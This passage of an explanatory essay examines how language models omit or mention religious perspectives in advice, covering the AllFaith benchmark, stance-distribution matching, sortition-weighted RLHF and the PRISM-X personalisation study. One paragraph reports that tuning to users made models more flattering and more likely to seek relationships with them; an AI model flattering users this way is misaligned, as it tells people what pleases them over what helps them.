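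The scoring makes this problem worse, because a model that always suggested a pastor would get full marks while ignoring every religion except Christianity. The Wild Hunt's article notes that the study didn't assess how well models represent Pagan, Indigenous, Hindu or Buddhist traditions. In a country where most people expect only the majority religion to come up, a model that followed expectations would mention only that religion. If most people expected no religion at all, the model could leave the subject out, and believers would miss a suggestion because they were in the minority.

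Expectations are still useful for finding questions where a model's silence deserves a closer look. Whether the model should then mention a perspective depends on whether it could help someone who hadn't thought of it, and on how much it would bother everyone else. A small faith can therefore deserve a mention even if few people expect it, as long as it is relevant to the person asking.

### Mentioning, asking and endorsing

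A model can mention a resource by saying that some people find it helps to talk to a chaplain. It can ask about a preference, such as whether the user would like a religious perspective. Or it can endorse a belief by telling the user that God has a plan for her. AllFaith would probably give all three full marks, although a developer could reasonably want the model to do one and never another.

Wingate and colleagues recommend acknowledging religious resources as one possible path, asking whether the user wants guidance from that perspective, or suggesting support such as clergy or prayer. In the interview, Wingate describes ending a response with one sentence that mentions religious perspectives on the question, with an offer to explore them. This is probably the best version when the model has no information about the user, because it names no faith, makes no claim about God and is easy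 to ignore.

A mention of religion becomes less even-handed as it gets more specific. "Talk to your pastor" assumes that the user is Christian, and "a pastor, rabbi or imam" still leaves out Hindus, Buddhists and people who practise alone. "Your religious community, if you have one" is duller but fairer. Longer discussions carry more risk, because Israelsen and colleagues found that models wrote more warmly about joining some religions than others. A model that went beyond offering to discuss religion and had a full conversation about it could favour particular faiths without openly endorsing any.

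Asking the user avoids some of this guesswork, but it takes up her time, may prompt her to reveal her religion to a company, and would be tiresome in every conversation. A model could ask when the answer would change its advice, for example when somebody is planning a funeral, and otherwise make a brief offer. Endorsement is much harder to justify, because even a user who asks for a Catholic answer can get an explanation of what the Church teaches without the model professing to believe it.

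### Setting a target for each perspective

Developers who want a model to mention religion more often could use stance-distribution matching, a method proposed by Dierking and colleagues. The developer sets how often each perspective should appear, then trains the model to maximize reward while staying near that mix. Ordinary preference tuning already subtracts a penalty from the reward when the model moves away from its original answers. The new method subtracts a second penalty, which grows as the mix of perspectives moves away from the target.

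For a single question, the ideal result has a simple form. Let *p*(*s*) be the share of answers that would express perspective *s* after ordinary tuning, and let *q*(*s*) be its target share. The new share is proportional to

*p*(*s*)<sup>1 − *α*</sup> × *q*(*s*)<sup>*α*</sup>

where *α* is the strength of the target, from 0 (no influence) to 1 (an exact match). Suppose ordinary tuning would leave religion in 1% of answers to a question about grief, and the developer wants it in 30%.

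| Strength of the target (*α*) | Answers that mention religion |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 0.5 | 6% |
| 0.75 | 14% |
| 0.9 | 23% |
| 1 | 30% |

A target of moderate strength therefore leaves the model nearly silent. But as long as the second penalty's strength stays fixed, stronger training for reward can't eliminate a perspective that the target includes, the way it can under ordinary tuning.

The method changes only how often each perspective appears, not the mix of answers within it. If nine in ten religious answers mention Christianity, nine in ten still will after religious answers become more common. A developer who cares about small faiths would need a separate target for each, and a judge that could recognise them. Tejeda y Moreno raised a similar problem about how OpenAI counts Pagan requests.

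One language model judges which questions involve the chosen perspectives, and another places each answer on a scale between two opposing positions. Measuring the mix for each question would take too many answers, so Dierking and colleagues pool the answers to all the relevant questions. Because of this pooling, a model could meet a 30% target by mentioning religion in every answer about funerals and in none about marriage.

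The researchers tested the method in two settings, using a small Llama model and questions about cultural values. The method made the model favour the rewarded side of one value while bringing its mix of views on another closer to the target. They call the test preliminary, and it didn't measure whether the model raised a subject the user hadn't mentioned. The method also requires extra judging during training, and somebody has to choose the target. People who disagree about when to mention religion would probably also disagree about whether the target should be 10% or 30%.

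### Changing whose preferences count

Another remedy is to make the raters more like the public. In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (February 2026), Sana, Wu and Wells used sortition, the kind of lottery that selects members of citizens' assemblies, to draw a panel of 145 people from the raters in the PRISM dataset. They set quotas for seven characteristics, including religion, based on the American adult population. The religion quota made the panel less secular than PRISM's raters as a whole.

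Researchers trained one copy of Llama 3.1 only on the panel's choices and another on everyone's choices, with each rater weighted by their chance of being selected for the panel. To compare the models, GPT-5.2 wrote 3,000 questions based on 75 principles that about 1,000 Americans had helped write in an earlier project, then ranked the models' answers. The panel model beat a model trained on everyone's unweighted choices 61.8% of the time, while the reweighted model beat it 52.0% of the time.

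The size of that difference is odd. Sana and colleagues prove that, averaged over many possible panels, training on a panel has the same objective as reweighting, so better representation alone should have helped both models about equally. The researchers trained on only one panel, which may have been a lucky draw. The panel model also made about 20 passes through its smaller dataset, compared with two passes for the full dataset. When the researchers retrained it for fewer steps, the ranking of the models stayed the same, so repetition is a less likely explanation.

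The panel kept only 5,737 of 57,750 comparisons. It was also less American than its quotas suggest, as only 56 of the 145 members were in the United States. Allocating places in proportion to population also does little for small groups. A faith with 1% of the population would get one or two members, whom the others could easily outvote.

Sana and colleagues didn't count mentions of any subject. Their panel also chose between answers that models had already written, so it could reward religious advice only when one of those answers included it. Putting the AllFaith questions to the panel model and the full-pool model would be an easy way to test whether a less secular set of raters makes any difference.

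Tuning a model to each user avoids the need for a single mix of preferences. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) invited PRISM's participants back two years later, and 530 people from 52 countries took part. Each person talked to four models without knowing which was which. One was a standard Llama model, one had a description of the user in its instructions, one had been tuned on everyone's earlier ratings, and one had been tuned to the individual.

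People preferred both of the tuned models to the other two, but tuning to the individual added little beyond tuning on everybody's ratings. Tuning also made the models wordier, more flattering and more likely to seek a relationship with the user. That is a serious problem for religious advice, which sometimes means telling people to apologise or change. A model tuned to please believers may offer comforting verses and leave out the demanding ones.

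Participants also favoured methods that ask people for their preferences over methods that infer them from chat history or demographics. This supports asking about religion instead of guessing, although the question was about personalisation in general. Kirk and colleagues mainly report results on preferences and behaviour, but their data could also help in studying omissions. Participants discussed their emotional wellbeing in one set of conversations and their values in another. The researchers are releasing all 8,473 conversations, so anyone could count how often each model brought up religion before the user did.

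Some developers build separate chatbots for particular faiths. Brown describes hyder.ai, which uses Shia Islamic sources and is meant to show where scholars disagree. Its founder, Raza Merchant, thought that general models had plenty of information about Islam but lacked the context to answer a Shia Muslim accurately. A service like this can give better answers to people who look for it, but it can't help someone who never thought to ask for a religious perspective. Its builders also have to decide which authorities speak for the faith.

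### Written policies and published audits

Publishing filter audits would show how much text on each subject a developer removes before training. The main drawbacks are that developers would have to sort pages by subject and might reveal something useful to competitors. Audits would probably help small faiths most, since there is so little text about them. The audits so far measured what filters flagged or removed, but not whether the trained models later left those subjects out. Publishing the results also won't change anything unless the developer acts on them.

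A written policy deals with omission more directly. Wingate would like AI companies to state how their models should handle religion, even if he disagrees with what they decide. A useful rule might allow one brief mention of religious support when a user asks for help with a serious personal problem. It could bar the model from naming a faith the user hasn't named, adding religion to answers to factual questions, or continuing with the subject if the user isn't interested. Other companies might have their models wait until the user raises religion. Either written policy would let people see and criticise the company's choice.

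A rule is easy to write, but a company that published one would attract complaints from people who wanted more religion and from people who wanted none. Models might also follow it mechanically and add the same sentence to every answer about a bad day at work. The AllFaith researchers left the models' standing instructions blank, so their results don't show what a rule would do. *When AI Is Your Pastor* (2026), a benchmark from the evaluation institute Fide AI, is better suited to that question because it treats a raw model, a guided default, a model configured with preferences and one that compares perspectives as separate conditions.

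A developer could test a written rule on omission in an afternoon by adding it to the model's instructions and repeating the 150 questions. The test should also include questions about dripping taps and the age of the universe, and some from users who say they have left a church. If the rule raised the model's score on questions about grief but also led it to refer those users back to a pastor, the rule would need rewriting.
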